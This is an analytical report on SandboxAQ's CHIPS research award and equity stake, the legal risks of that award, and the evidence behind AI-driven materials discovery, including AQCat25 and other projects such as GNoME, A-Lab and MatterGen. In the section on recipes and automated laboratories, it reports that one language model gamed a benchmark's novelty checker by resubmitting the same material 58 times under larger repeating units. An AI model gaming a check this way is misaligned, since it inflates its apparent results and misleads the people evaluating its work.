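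In April the department moved the case from Delaware's Court of Chancery to the federal district court there (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). The case was still open in late November, when newly public filings alleged that President Trump had threatened Intel's board with "consequences" if it refused (Morales, *Lawsuit reveals Trump’s alleged strong-arming of Intel*, 2026).

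Only part of this case would apply to SandboxAQ. Intel had already won its grants when, according to Paisner, the government made a new demand, whereas SandboxAQ sought new money under a notice that mentioned equity. Nobody has alleged that the department threatened SandboxAQ. But section 4659 applies to both manufacturing and research awards, so a ruling that it does not allow the government to take shares would undermine both deals. SandboxAQ's deal could still survive because of the investment fund, which Congress created only for the research programme. The court might also decide the Intel case on the directors' duties, without ruling on the statute.

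Earlier profit-sharing clauses in manufacturing awards are a weak precedent for either deal. GAO found that the department included them to discourage companies from understating their expected profits to win larger grants, rather than to make money.

### Who could bring a challenge

No one appears to have sued over the SandboxAQ award by early December 2026. A SandboxAQ shareholder could copy Paisner's approach, but the company is private, its main investors are large institutions, and the award brought it $500 million. Those investors have little reason to complain unless the department got its shares very cheaply.

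A competitor would have a stronger motive to sue. Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, which would be easier for a company that had applied to the same notice with a rival magnet or coolant and lost than for one that had never applied. The company would also have to start its case without the details of SandboxAQ's equity agreement, which GAO withheld because they are proprietary.

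Taxpayers and individual members of Congress can rarely sue over federal spending they consider unlawful, so Lofgren's better options are political. Congress could use a spending bill to forbid equity stakes, or it could authorise them and set conditions. In 2026 it was considering amending the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies that matter to national defence, to formally allow the president to take stakes in companies. The law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. The amendment might not cover an award made under the CHIPS Act, and critics could cite it as evidence that the government had previously lacked the power to take stakes.

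The Commerce Department could also turn against the deal. In August 2025 it told Natcast that their agreement was void, based on new advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office had previously approved Natcast's creation, then decided that its reasoning had been wrong. A later commerce secretary who agreed with Lofgren could ask the office to look again at the shares in SandboxAQ.

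## How SandboxAQ's software searches for new materials

The supporters' case depends on a search method that few people outside SandboxAQ have examined. SandboxAQ describes the method as three layers, in which simulations produce data, models learn from the data, and automated workflows take candidates through repeated rounds of design, manufacture and testing.

SandboxAQ does not appear to have published a technical account of its whole ReAQT platform. It offers AQVolt, a set of models for solid-state battery materials. The most detailed public evidence on its method concerns AQCat, its model for screening catalysts, which covers only one of the four programme areas.

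### Simulating atoms with quantum mechanics

Much of a material's behaviour depends on how much energy its atoms have in different arrangements. Atoms settle into arrangements with low energy, and a chemical reaction runs quickly if they need little extra energy to get from the starting arrangement to the final one. In principle, the equations of quantum mechanics give these energies, but an exact calculation has to treat all the electrons together, which makes it impossible for all but very small systems.

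Density functional theory (DFT) makes the problem manageable by working with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, no matter how many electrons there are, and physicists proved in the 1960s that it determines the lowest energy the system can have. They still lack an exact formula for one part of that energy, which comes from the subtler ways electrons avoid one another. DFT software approximates this part with a formula called a functional, and different functionals give somewhat different answers for the same atoms.

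A user enters the atoms and their positions, and the software calculates the total energy and the force on each atom. To find a stable structure, it moves each atom slightly in the direction of the force on it, recalculates, and repeats until the forces almost vanish. Chemists call this process a relaxation. In SandboxAQ's catalyst work, one relaxation could take up to 800 steps, each with its own DFT calculation.

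Computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms because the software builds the density from wave-like functions called orbitals, roughly one for each pair of electrons. Doubling the number of atoms doubles both the number of orbitals and the amount of numbers needed to describe each one. The software also has to keep every orbital mathematically independent of every other, and the number of pairs quadruples. The work therefore grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so a calculation takes about eight times as long with twice as many atoms and about a thousand times as long with ten times as many. According to SandboxAQ's *What Are Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, this limits DFT in practice to fairly simple reactions on idealised surfaces of one or two elements.

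Molecular dynamics uses the same forces to simulate how atoms move. The software calculates the forces, lets the atoms move for a tiny fraction of a second, and calculates the forces again. These runs can supply training data on the distorted arrangements that heat produces, most of which a relaxation towards the lowest energy would miss.

### Training a model on the results

A machine-learned potential leaves out the electrons. It takes the type and position of each atom and predicts the energy and forces that DFT would have given. In its usual form, the total energy is a sum of contributions from the N atoms:

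E = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

A neural network calculates each contribution from the atom's element and from its neighbours within a fixed distance. The force on atom i is then minus the gradient of the energy with respect to that atom's position:

F_i = −∂E/∂r_i

The minus sign means the force pushes an atom towards lower energy. Because each contribution depends only on nearby atoms, the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, not to its cube.

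AQCat differs from this form in two ways. It predicts the forces through a separate output instead of deriving them from the energy, which is faster but does not guarantee that the forces and energy agree. The energy it predicts is the adsorption energy, the change in energy when a molecule sticks to a surface, rather than the total energy of all the atoms.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce a score called the loss. AQCat's default is a weighted sum of its errors against DFT:

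loss = 4 × energy error + 100 × force error

The forces make up most of this sum. They also provide most of the information, since a structure of 50 atoms has one energy but 150 force components, three for each atom.

SandboxAQ's *AQCat25, A Dataset of 11 Million Industrially Relevant Catalytic Energies* (2025) defines the company's large quantitative models (LQMs) as models trained on "scientific, rather than linguistic, data". This is more accurate than the description in Quantum Computing Report, a trade news site, which wrote that LQMs "are trained directly on the fundamental laws of physics". AQCat does not solve the equations of quantum mechanics. Its designers built in one physical rule, that rotating a structure leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. The model learns nearly everything else from numbers that DFT produced, so where DFT is wrong, even a perfectly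 trained model will be wrong in the same way.

In a well-known case, common functionals place carbon monoxide in a hollow between platinum atoms, whereas experiments find it on top of a single atom. Peuch, Whiteside and colleagues (2026) tested open models on this problem in *Assessing the Transferability of General-Purpose Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Heterogeneous Catalysis*. They counted a model as accurate if it chose the same site as its functional, whether or not experiments agree. This is a fair test of the machine learning, but a fab can't use it to determine whether the catalyst will work.

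### From a million candidates to the laboratory

SandboxAQ's *How AQCat Models Magnetic Catalysts Other Tools Get Wrong* (2026) describes AQCat's screening procedure as automatic. The software cuts a crystal to expose a surface and places a molecule at many points on it. The model shifts the atoms in each arrangement to lower its energy, and the software reports the arrangement with the lowest energy and how strongly the molecule binds there. Binding strength is a useful first filter because a molecule that binds too tightly blocks the surface, while one that binds too loosely leaves before it reacts.

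Candidates that pass then go through more careful calculations. SandboxAQ's *AI-Powered Materials Discovery* describes checking how a catalyst particle's shape and its supporting material affect the result, then ranking the shortlist again. The company also aims to feed the predicted reaction rates into reactor simulations, and says it validated this with an unnamed oil and gas partner. Laboratory partners then make and test the few remaining candidates.

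The second round of calculations matters because good candidates are rare, and even a precise screen will then return mostly bad ones.

Suppose that 100 of a million candidate materials are suitable, and that a screen passes 90 per cent of the suitable ones and 1 per cent of the rest. It would pass 90 suitable materials and 9,999 false positives, so fewer than one in a hundred of the materials that pass would be suitable.

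That is still a large improvement, because screening raises the share of good candidates from one in 10,000 to about one in 112. SandboxAQ says that conventional laboratories test fewer than 100 catalysts a week. At 100 a week, a laboratory that picked at random would need about two years, on average, to reach its first good candidate, compared with little more than a week if it worked from the screened list. If the screen wrongly passed only 0.1 per cent of bad candidates, about one in twelve on the list would be good. SandboxAQ does not appear to have published the share of good candidates caught or the share of bad ones passed for any of the four programmes.

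Choosing the highest-ranked candidates also tends to select materials that the model has overrated. Among a million predictions, some materials will reach the top of the list only because the model's errors happened to favour them. The average error on a test set can therefore understate the error among the candidates a company chooses.

### The AQCat25 study

SandboxAQ trained its catalyst model on a dataset called AQCat25. The paper *AQCat25* (Allam, Wander and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and the models trained on it. The journal *npj Computational Materials* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026. Seventeen of the 19 authors work at SandboxAQ and the other two at Nvidia, which owns shares in SandboxAQ.

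The researchers wanted to fill a gap in Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20), a much larger public dataset from Meta whose calculations ignored electron spin. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet that can point in one of two directions. In most materials these magnets cancel out, but in iron, cobalt and nickel they do not, and the imbalance changes how strongly molecules bind to the surface. Calculations that include spin require considerably more computation, so large datasets have often omitted it. Models trained on those datasets do poorly on cheap, abundant metals that industry would like to use in place of precious ones.

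AQCat25 contains 13.5 million DFT calculations on about 47,000 combinations of a molecule and a surface. Each calculation gives the energy and forces for one fixed arrangement of atoms. The researchers included spin wherever a material contained any of 12 metals, including iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese and tungsten. They described the electrons in finer detail than OC20 had, and added six elements that it lacked: lithium, magnesium, barium, lanthanum, cerium and fluorine. They limited the crystals to at most three elements and 30 atoms in the repeating unit.

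More than half of the calculations come from relaxations. To help the model handle unstable arrangements of atoms as well, the researchers ran short molecular dynamics simulations at 900 kelvin (about 630°C), moved atoms out of place at random, and put molecules on surfaces in the distorted shapes they take midway through a reaction. SandboxAQ has released about 11.1 million of the calculations for non-commercial use on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, on a page titled *AQCat25 Dataset*, and promises to release the rest.

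The researchers first took EquiformerV2, an existing open model trained on OC20, and trained it further on AQCat25 alone. It improved on AQCat25 but became much worse on OC20, a known problem called catastrophic forgetting. They then trained a model from scratch on AQCat25 together with 20 million examples from OC20. They labeled each calculation by whether it included spin and by its level of detail, so that the model could treat the two kinds of data differently.

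The errors below are average differences from DFT results for the 31-million-parameter versions. Energies are in electronvolts (eV) and forces in eV per ångström (one ten-billionth of a metre).

| Model | AQCat25 energy error | AQCat25 force error | OC20 energy error | OC20 force error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on OC20 only | 1.268 | 0.099 | 0.301 | 0.019 |
| Then trained on AQCat25 alone | 0.376 | 0.018 | 0.440 | 0.059 |
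| Trained on both from scratch | 0.349 | 0.017 | 0.290 | 0.020 |

Joint training worked, since the final model roughly matches the old one on OC20 and is far better on the new data. But the drop in error from 1.268 to 0.349 eV, which SandboxAQ quotes to promote AQCat, exaggerates the improvement. Allam and colleagues caution that they tested the old model on crystals whose dimensions they had calculated with the new settings, so its score does not measure how well it could do on those materials with consistent settings. Some of the test materials also contained elements that were not in the old model's training data.

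A second test was closer to real screening. The researchers chose 109 pairs of a molecule and a surface, placed each molecule in 50 positions, and relaxed every arrangement once with DFT and once with the model. The model's lowest adsorption energy came within 0.1 eV of DFT's for 69.9 per cent of the pairs, with an average error of 0.12 eV. The old model's figures were 48.2 per cent and 0.28 eV. SandboxAQ describes this as "the same test", but the researchers left out pairs containing the six new elements when they scored the old model, because they expected it to do badly on them. The gap on all 109 pairs is therefore probably wider.

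#### Performance on unfamiliar materials

SandboxAQ needs a model that works on materials nobody has tried. The researchers held back nearly 3,000 test systems in which the molecule, the crystal or both were absent from the training data. Each absent crystal has a new structure but may have the same chemical composition as a training crystal, so this test is easier than a search for new chemistry. Allam and colleagues broke the errors down by magnetism, type of material, and whether OC20 contained all the elements.

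Accuracy was best on metals. It was worse for materials containing at least one of the new elements, although the 109-pair test showed no strong difference between new and familiar elements. Energy predictions were very poor on surfaces made entirely of non-metals such as carbon, fluorine and chlorine. Training from scratch instead of adapting the old model reduced the average error on these surfaces by about 1 eV. These outliers help explain why the average error is 0.349 eV over the whole test set but 0.12 eV in the 109-pair test.

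The researchers blame the way they defined the energy. An adsorption energy compares the surface with and without the molecule, and a soft organic surface can rearrange so much that the comparison is no longer reliable. They add that such surfaces are "not necessarily of catalytic interest" and that a model of total energy would handle them better. That is reasonable for a catalyst programme, but AQCat's accuracy on metals is very little evidence of how well SandboxAQ can predict the behaviour of carbon-based coolants.

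AQCat is also "spin-aware" only in a limited sense. It receives one label for the whole structure, spin on or off, and no information about which way each atom's magnetism points, so it cannot distinguish between two magnetic states of the same atoms. According to *Spin-informed universal graph neural networks for simulating magnetic ordering* (2025), general-purpose potentials lack the inputs for predicting magnetic order. AQCat's single label does not provide them. When Allam and colleagues switched the label, predicted energies changed a great deal for magnetic materials and barely at all for others, as one would hope, but they wrote that confirming the model had learned the correct physics would take further analysis.

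#### What an error of 0.1 eV means

An error of a tenth of an electronvolt is small by the standards of this field, but reaction rates depend exponentially on energy.

A reaction's rate is proportional to exp(−E_a/k_BT), where E_a is the energy barrier the atoms must cross, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, k_BT is 0.0259 eV, so an error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of exp(0.1/0.0259), or about 48.

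The same error changes the rate less at higher temperatures, only about fivefold at 700 kelvin, which helps with industrial catalysts that run hot. AQCat's published error is also for adsorption energies, not energy barriers, though the two tend to rise and fall together across similar reactions.

Screening depends more on ranking the candidates correctly than on predicting their exact rates. If the model overestimates every adsorption energy by 0.1 eV, the ranking does not change. Errors that vary from one material to the next are more harmful because they can place a mediocre catalyst above a good one. SandboxAQ has published average errors, which combine both kinds.

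### Where the 20,000-fold speed-up comes from

SandboxAQ was using the figure before it released the model. insideHPC's *SandboxAQ Releases AQCat25 Dataset for Materials Discovery with AI* (2025) included the figure in September 2025, when only the dataset was available.

SandboxAQ explained the baseline a month later in *Introducing our AQCat25-EV2 Models for AI-Accelerated Catalysis Discovery* (2025). It wrote that laboratories screen between two and 30 catalysts a week and that DFT raises that number "by perhaps 10-100X". It described a further 20,000-fold gain as the promise of AI models that learn from DFT. That figure is therefore relative to DFT, not laboratory work, and the company was not reporting a measurement.

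The wording became firmer the next day, when a SandboxAQ press release, reproduced in Chemical Online's *SandboxAQ Launches Quantitative AI Model To Accelerate Catalysis Breakthroughs* (2025), presented "up to 20,000X faster" as the speed of the company's own model. In June 2026, SandboxAQ (2026) added that this came "without sacrificing accuracy", which is hard to reconcile with results that differ from DFT's by more than 0.1 eV in about three cases out of ten. In the August release of AQCat, SandboxAQ repeated the 20,000 figure, while its head of catalysis science, Aayush Singh, said "thousands of times".

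Allam and colleagues did not include a timing test in their paper, and there seems to be no other public test of the claim. Nobody can reproduce the figure without knowing the size of the surface, the hardware and the number of steps. DFT's computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, while the model's grows roughly in proportion to that number, so the speed-up grows roughly as its square. A large system could therefore yield a much higher figure than a small one, and a claim of "up to" a given speed-up is compatible with both.

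A rough check suggests the claim is plausible. SandboxAQ's *Introducing AQCat25* reports that the first version of the dataset took 400,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) for 40,000 systems, or about ten hours each. A 20,000-fold speedup would reduce that to just under two seconds. SandboxAQ advertises results "in seconds instead of days", which suggests a similar ratio. The product documentation gives a time of minutes, but both statements can be true because the full procedure relaxes a molecule in many positions.

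If one DFT calculation takes 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours), a million run in sequence take about 634 years. At 20,000 times the speed, each calculation takes one second, and a million take about 12 days.

If run in parallel on 1,000 processors, the DFT calculations would take seven to eight months and the model about 17 minutes. The method's main attraction is that it turns a possible but very expensive search into a routine one.

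The speed gain shrinks once the team checks its shortlist with DFT. In the earlier illustration, 10,089 candidates passed the screen. Recalculating them in sequence, at 20,000 seconds each, would take about 6.4 years, compared with 12 days for the screening. The whole search would then run about 100 times faster than DFT alone, not 20,000 times. Doubling the model's speed would save six days, whereas halving false positives would save more than three years. Greater accuracy would therefore probably help SandboxAQ's programmes more than further speed, though neither would shorten the time needed to make and test a material.

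### How AQCat compares with open models

No independent group appears to have published a test of AQCat's accuracy. The August press release quotes one academic user, Joe Gauthier of Texas Tech University, who said that faster calculations change "the scale of questions my group can ask". Allam and colleagues thank Gauthier in their paper for discussions and feedback.

Many competing models are free to download, and researchers compare them on public benchmarks. The best known is Matbench Discovery, which tests how well a model predicts the stability, structure and vibrations of crystals and combines the results into one score. Matbench Discovery's *EquFlash* (2025) lists a score of 0.888 for a model from June 2025, and Matbench Discovery's *EquFlashV2* (2026) lists 0.907 for its successor a year later. EquFlashV2 has open code and open training data, and it derives its forces from the energy.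 In February 2026, PET-OAM-XL, a model from the Swiss university EPFL, took first place, according to NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* (2026). These models deal with bulk crystals, so they are relevant to magnets and solid batteries. AQCat predicts adsorption on surfaces, so its published results cannot be compared with these scores.

A model's score on crystals is a poor guide to its performance on catalysts. Peuch and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge, built a benchmark called HetCat26 and ran 18 open models on it in September 2026. The tests covered surfaces, adsorption and reaction barriers. The three best models had average errors of 7.8, 8.5 and 11.6 per cent relative to DFT. PET-OAM-XL did comparatively badly because it described molecules on surfaces less well. Newer models were not reliably better. The most accurate model,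 eSEN-30M-OAM, dates from March 2025, while one from July 2026 had an average error of 30.7 per cent.

Two findings are relevant to SandboxAQ's approach. Most models predicted reaction barriers well but made larger errors on adsorption, which AQCat is designed to predict, so there is room for a specialised model to do better. Three models that combined several kinds of training data, including catalyst data, and kept them separate inside the model all performed well. SandboxAQ's joint training with labels uses a similar idea.

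Peuch and colleagues left out models trained on AQCat25 because SandboxAQ had used a different functional. A comparison would have confused the difference between functionals with the models' errors. The decision was sound, but it means the study does not show how AQCat ranks.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is with Meta's Universal Model for Atoms (UMA), which was trained on about 500 million structures. In an earlier version of the lowest-energy test, with different molecules and surfaces, UMA's three sizes came within 0.1 eV of DFT in 68.4, 71.1 and 74.4 per cent of cases. AQCat did so in 69.9 per cent of cases, on a set that includes magnetic metals and elements missing from OC20. The models cannot be strictly ranked because the test sets differ, but these results do not suggest that AQCat is generally more accurate than the best open models. Its advantage probably lies in magnetic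 catalysts.

Allam and colleagues seem to agree. They wrote that they had not concentrated on adapting UMA "because of licensing issues", but expected it to perform even better than their own models. The architecture they used already has an openly licensed successor, EquiformerV3. On a standard portion of OC20, it predicts energies 17 per cent more accurately and forces 8 per cent more accurately than the previous best, and takes 40 per cent less computing to train, according to *A new AI architecture advancing the frontier of chemical simulation*, an announcement by Mirror Physics, one of EquiformerV3's developers.

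SandboxAQ and its competitors could all adopt the newer architecture. The data is harder to copy, because it took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to produce and other companies need a licence to use it commercially. That lead may become easier to close, though. Allam and colleagues found that they had spent too much effort on repeated calculations for the same surfaces. They recommend covering more materials and stopping each relaxation after 40 to 80 steps instead of running up to 800. SandboxAQ can apply these lessons when it builds datasets for the other three programmes, and others can apply them too because the paper is public.

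## Whether AI predictions become usable materials

SandboxAQ's published accuracy figures compare its model with DFT, which is itself a calculation. To learn whether a predicted material exists and is useful, someone has to make it. Several groups outside SandboxAQ have tried to make predicted materials over the past decade or so. Their success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, and none of the materials they made appears to be on sale or in use in a fab.

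### How researchers decide that a material is new

Most of these projects look for crystals, and they start by checking stability. A compound tends to break down if other compounds of the same elements would have less total energy. Researchers therefore calculate the energies of all the known and proposed compounds of a set of elements and find the lowest energy that any combination can reach at each composition. They call this boundary the convex hull. A compound on the hull counts as stable, and one slightly above it may still form.

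The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, where each position holds one particular element. In a hot furnace, similar elements often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder. The material that forms is then different from the one predicted, and is often one that chemists already knew. About half the entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals have some disorder.

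Chemists usually check what they have made by scattering X-rays off a powder and comparing the pattern with the one they expected. This works poorly when two elements have nearly the same number of electrons. Iron and cobalt differ by one electron, so ordered and disordered mixtures of them produce almost identical patterns.

### The claims of 2023 and 2024

Google DeepMind made the biggest claim. In 2023 it used GNoME, a set of neural networks trained on DFT results, to predict roughly 380,000 crystals that it counted as new and stable. DeepMind said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of its predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in a 2024 commentary in *Chemistry of Materials* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed again to the crystals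 that others had made. Those crystals are good evidence that the calculations can be right, but weaker evidence of discovery, because the chemists made them without GNoME's help.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make predicted compounds. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a model interpreted the X-ray patterns. After 17 days the researchers reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and chemists had already reported most of the others.

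The A-Lab researchers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, conceded part of this in the *Author Correction* to their paper, writing that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then checked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36, with four inconclusive. The resulting success rate is 63 per cent, counting partly disordered versions of targets as successes. The robots can clearly make materials quickly, but they may not have found anything that chemists did not already have.

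Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set out to find a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries ions between the electrodes. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (Chen and Nguyen, 2024) describes a search of more than 32 million candidates on about 1,000 virtual machines. In under 80 hours, the software predicted that around half a million might be stable and narrowed these to 18 promising ones. The team then made and tested one family, chlorides of sodium, lithium and yttrium, and found that they conducted ions. It described the compounds as having potential for batteries, not as a finished product.

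### MatterGen's one synthesised material

Microsoft's next system, MatterGen, generates new crystal structures instead of ranking a list of candidates. It is a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators. It starts with random atoms in a random repeating unit and refines the elements, their positions and the unit's shape until they form a plausible crystal. Users can also request a property, such as stiffness or magnetic strength.

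In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained MatterGen on about 608,000 structures and used DFT to check 1,024 of the structures it generated. Three quarters were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, which the researchers counted as stable, but only 3 per cent were below it. MatterGen also reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally known crystals that were not in its training data, which is fairly convincing evidence that it has learned what real crystals look like.

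The laboratory evidence comes from one compound. The researchers set a target bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals, and MatterGen generated TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They made a disordered version of the compound and measured 169 gigapascals, about 16 per cent below the target.

In April 2026 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt re-analyzed the X-ray data in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* and argued that the sample belongs to a family of tantalum-chromium oxides that chemists first described in 1971. One member, with equal amounts of the two metals, was in the reference data that Microsoft used to check for novelty. The published structures look different at first, but rotating one of them by 90 degrees makes their atoms line up to within the measurement error.

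Juelsholt also found that the Microsoft team had set the atoms' thermal motion to zero when it fitted the data, which is physically impossible. A fit with realistic motion showed that the sample contained 43 per cent tantalum and 57 per cent chromium, rather than the intended one third and two thirds, so it was even closer to the known oxide. That oxide is also stiffer than the team's intended material, with a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals.

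Juelsholt concedes that nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, and that the new estimate of the composition could also be wrong because the instrument details needed to correct the data were missing. Juelsholt also found no other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some disordered iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had flagged themselves. Microsoft still presents the compound as a novel material on its product page, *MatterGen*.

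The error matters for anyone who plans to license formulas. Zeni and colleagues knew that disorder was a problem, so they had added 117,652 disordered crystals to their reference set and written software to match ordered structures with disordered ones. They still failed to recognize a 55-year-old oxide. A company in SandboxAQ's position would want a crystallographer to check each promising candidate before it spent money on a patent or a pilot plant.

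Older methods remain competitive. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* compares four generative AI techniques with two simple ones, including ion exchange, in which software replaces elements in known compounds with similar ones. Ion exchange was better at proposing new, stable materials, although many of them closely resembled known ones. The AI techniques were better at proposing new kinds of structure and, with enough training data, materials with a desired property.

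### A test of 34 predictions

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida published the most informative test so far. They picked 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc under argon and examined the products with X-rays. They held some samples at 1,000°C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into the predicted order.

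Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal at the intended composition, but two of those had a different structure from the one the databases rated most stable. Ten formed a disordered version of the predicted structure, and one formed a different disordered mixture. Eleven separated into several substances, mostly known ones. The group could not identify what had formed in the last four. The number of successes could be as high as 11, because the X-ray data for three of the disordered products fitted the predicted structure as well as the disordered one.

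Chemists had already reported three of the eight, though the group learned this only from a more thorough literature search after making them. Only three were completely new: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. All three contain platinum, so few manufacturers would want them in bulk, but the group was testing stability, not looking for products.

Disorder accounted for 11 of the failures, and 11 compounds separated into several substances. A separate machine-learning model could often identify disorder from the chemical formula alone. None of the 14 compounds to which it gave more than a 50 per cent chance of disorder formed as predicted. Small energy differences also mattered. One compound settled into a structure only 0.008 eV per atom above the predicted one, a twelfth of the margin within which Zeni and colleagues count a crystal as stable. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one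 database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for rules that would have picked out the successes. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the hull in one of the databases, and had a structure that would remain stable when its atoms vibrated. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. With these filters, a laboratory would need about 1.4 attempts for each success instead of more than four. The group checked the vibrations with a machine-learned potential, so software like SandboxAQ's could do this step with little computing time. However, the group found the rules using these same 34 results, and the rules may work less well on a new set.

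Earlier tests, which the Florida group also reviews, show how much the choice of target matters. One team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from a single, well-understood chemical family and all far below the hull by the team's own calculations. Another tried to make 15 sulphides and selenides from combinations of elements with no known three-element compound, and none formed. A third made seven of 16 compounds from a database, six of which chemists had reported before.

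| Project | Candidates | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | Roughly 380,000 predicted stable | 736, by other laboratories | Usefulness and novelty disputed |
| A-Lab | 57 attempted | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to critics |
| Microsoft and Pacific Northwest | 32 million screened, 18 shortlisted | One family of chlorides | New compositions |
| MatterGen | 1,024 checked with DFT | 1, in disordered form | No, according to Juelsholt |
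| University of Florida | 34 attempted | 8 | 3 compounds |

In SandboxAQ's four programmes, a search for familiar types of compound should have a higher success rate, but chemists have had longer to find the good ones. The results for crystals are also more relevant to magnets and solid batteries than to liquid coolants, which are made of molecules and fail for other reasons, such as toxicity or an unsuitable boiling point.

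### Recipes and automated laboratories

Even a stable compound is unusable without a recipe for making it. In August 2026, the company Discovered Materials used its *Material Discovery Bench* to test seven general-purpose language models as research agents. They searched for an electrical insulator that conducts heat well enough to cool stacked chips, and found more than 500 previously unknown materials with suitable calculated properties. The company also asked for a recipe for each material. A reviewer judged only one recipe plausible enough to attempt, and the company was still trying to make that material when it published the results.

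OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced that recipe, but 81 per cent of the recipes it submitted for new materials had critical flaws, as did 96 per cent of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria that experts had written, with checks by those experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores may be out of date.

The benchmark also had trouble judging novelty. On one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the novelty checker counted as different crystals. Juelsholt's complaint about MatterGen was similar, because software had also failed to recognise that two descriptions referred to the same structure.

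Other researchers are working on recipes directly. *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Berkeley Lab has built a model of what happens as ingredients heat up, including which temporary compounds form and which impurities remain. The model covers only certain solids, but if the approach extends to more, AI could shorten the laboratory stage as well as the search. One obstacle is that chemists seldom publish failed syntheses, so a model has few examples of what does not work.

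Automation can also shorten the rounds of testing. The US Department of Energy is funding AlphaFilm, a project on the thin films that make up parts of a chip. Martynenko (2026), in *HPCWire covers Mat3ra AlphaFilm*, writes that each cycle of developing a film now takes weeks or months, and that the project aims to cut this to days or hours. Mat3ra, which leads the project, says simulation alone is not enough because real films are full of defects and irregularities that researchers have to measure. The project is in its first phase, and the promised speed-up of as much as 30 times is still a goal.

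In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of automated laboratories, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field measures itself badly and should judge a laboratory by the quality of the evidence its records provide, not by a single acceleration factor. The A-Lab dispute supports their view because it was never about how fast the robots worked.

### Coolants, investors and industrial partners

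The best-known example involving a fluid is Microsoft's coolant for data centres. In May 2025 the company announced that its Discovery platform had found the PFAS-free coolant in about 200 hours, or a little over eight days, and that chemists had made a prototype in under four months. Laboratory work took up most of the time after the search.

A prototype is still some way from a product. The coolant is for immersion cooling, which submerges whole computers in liquid. Microsoft has separately written that it had investigated immersion cooling but was not using it in its data centres, so the most likely first customer had no immediate use for the fluid. The prototype also has no obvious bearing on whether a fab would accept the coolant, since a fab would need it to survive in different machines at different temperatures.

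Chip companies seem interested in AI-designed materials. In July 2026 the British company CuspAI launched an "AI Materials Foundry" with more than 45 partners, including Nvidia, Meta and Samsung, and confirmed a $450 million funding round, according to Dina (2026) in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*. The partners' statements appear in imec's *CuspAI launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a global network to accelerate breakthrough discoveries*. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, looks forward to "dramatically compressing" the time from concept to viable material. Tokyo Electron, another toolmaker, thinks the idea could disrupt the industry's business model, and the memory maker Kioxia hopes to get new materials for its chips.

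All of these are expectations, and none of the statements mentions a material in trials. But CuspAI has named toolmakers and chipmakers that want to take part, and a new material can't enter production without such companies. SandboxAQ still hasn't named its manufacturing partners.

### SandboxAQ's laboratory record

SandboxAQ does not appear to have published laboratory measurements of any new material its software proposed for the four programmes. Its main peer-reviewed result in materials, AQCat25, is a dataset and a set of models, and the paper reports no catalysts made as a result.

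The company describes the work in stronger terms. SandboxAQ's *AQCat25 Brings Spin-Aware Foundation Models to Real-World Catalysts* (2026) presents it as moving the field from "conceptual promise to a practical engine for industrial catalyst discovery". Hidary called it "a breakthrough in catalyst discovery" in a LinkedIn post quoted in Taos News' *SandboxAQ, Led by CEO Jack Hidary, Publishes Spin-Aware Catalysis AI Research*. The paper supports a claim about computational chemistry, but not yet one about discovered catalysts.

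SandboxAQ may have results that it has not made public. Industrial customers often keep such work secret, and the CHIPS R&D Office asks applicants for a detailed technical proposal, so officials may have seen laboratory data that outsiders have not. Still, the GNoME, A-Lab and MatterGen papers included enough detail for other chemists to find mistakes in them. Chemists cannot check SandboxAQ's materials in the same way until the company publishes some.

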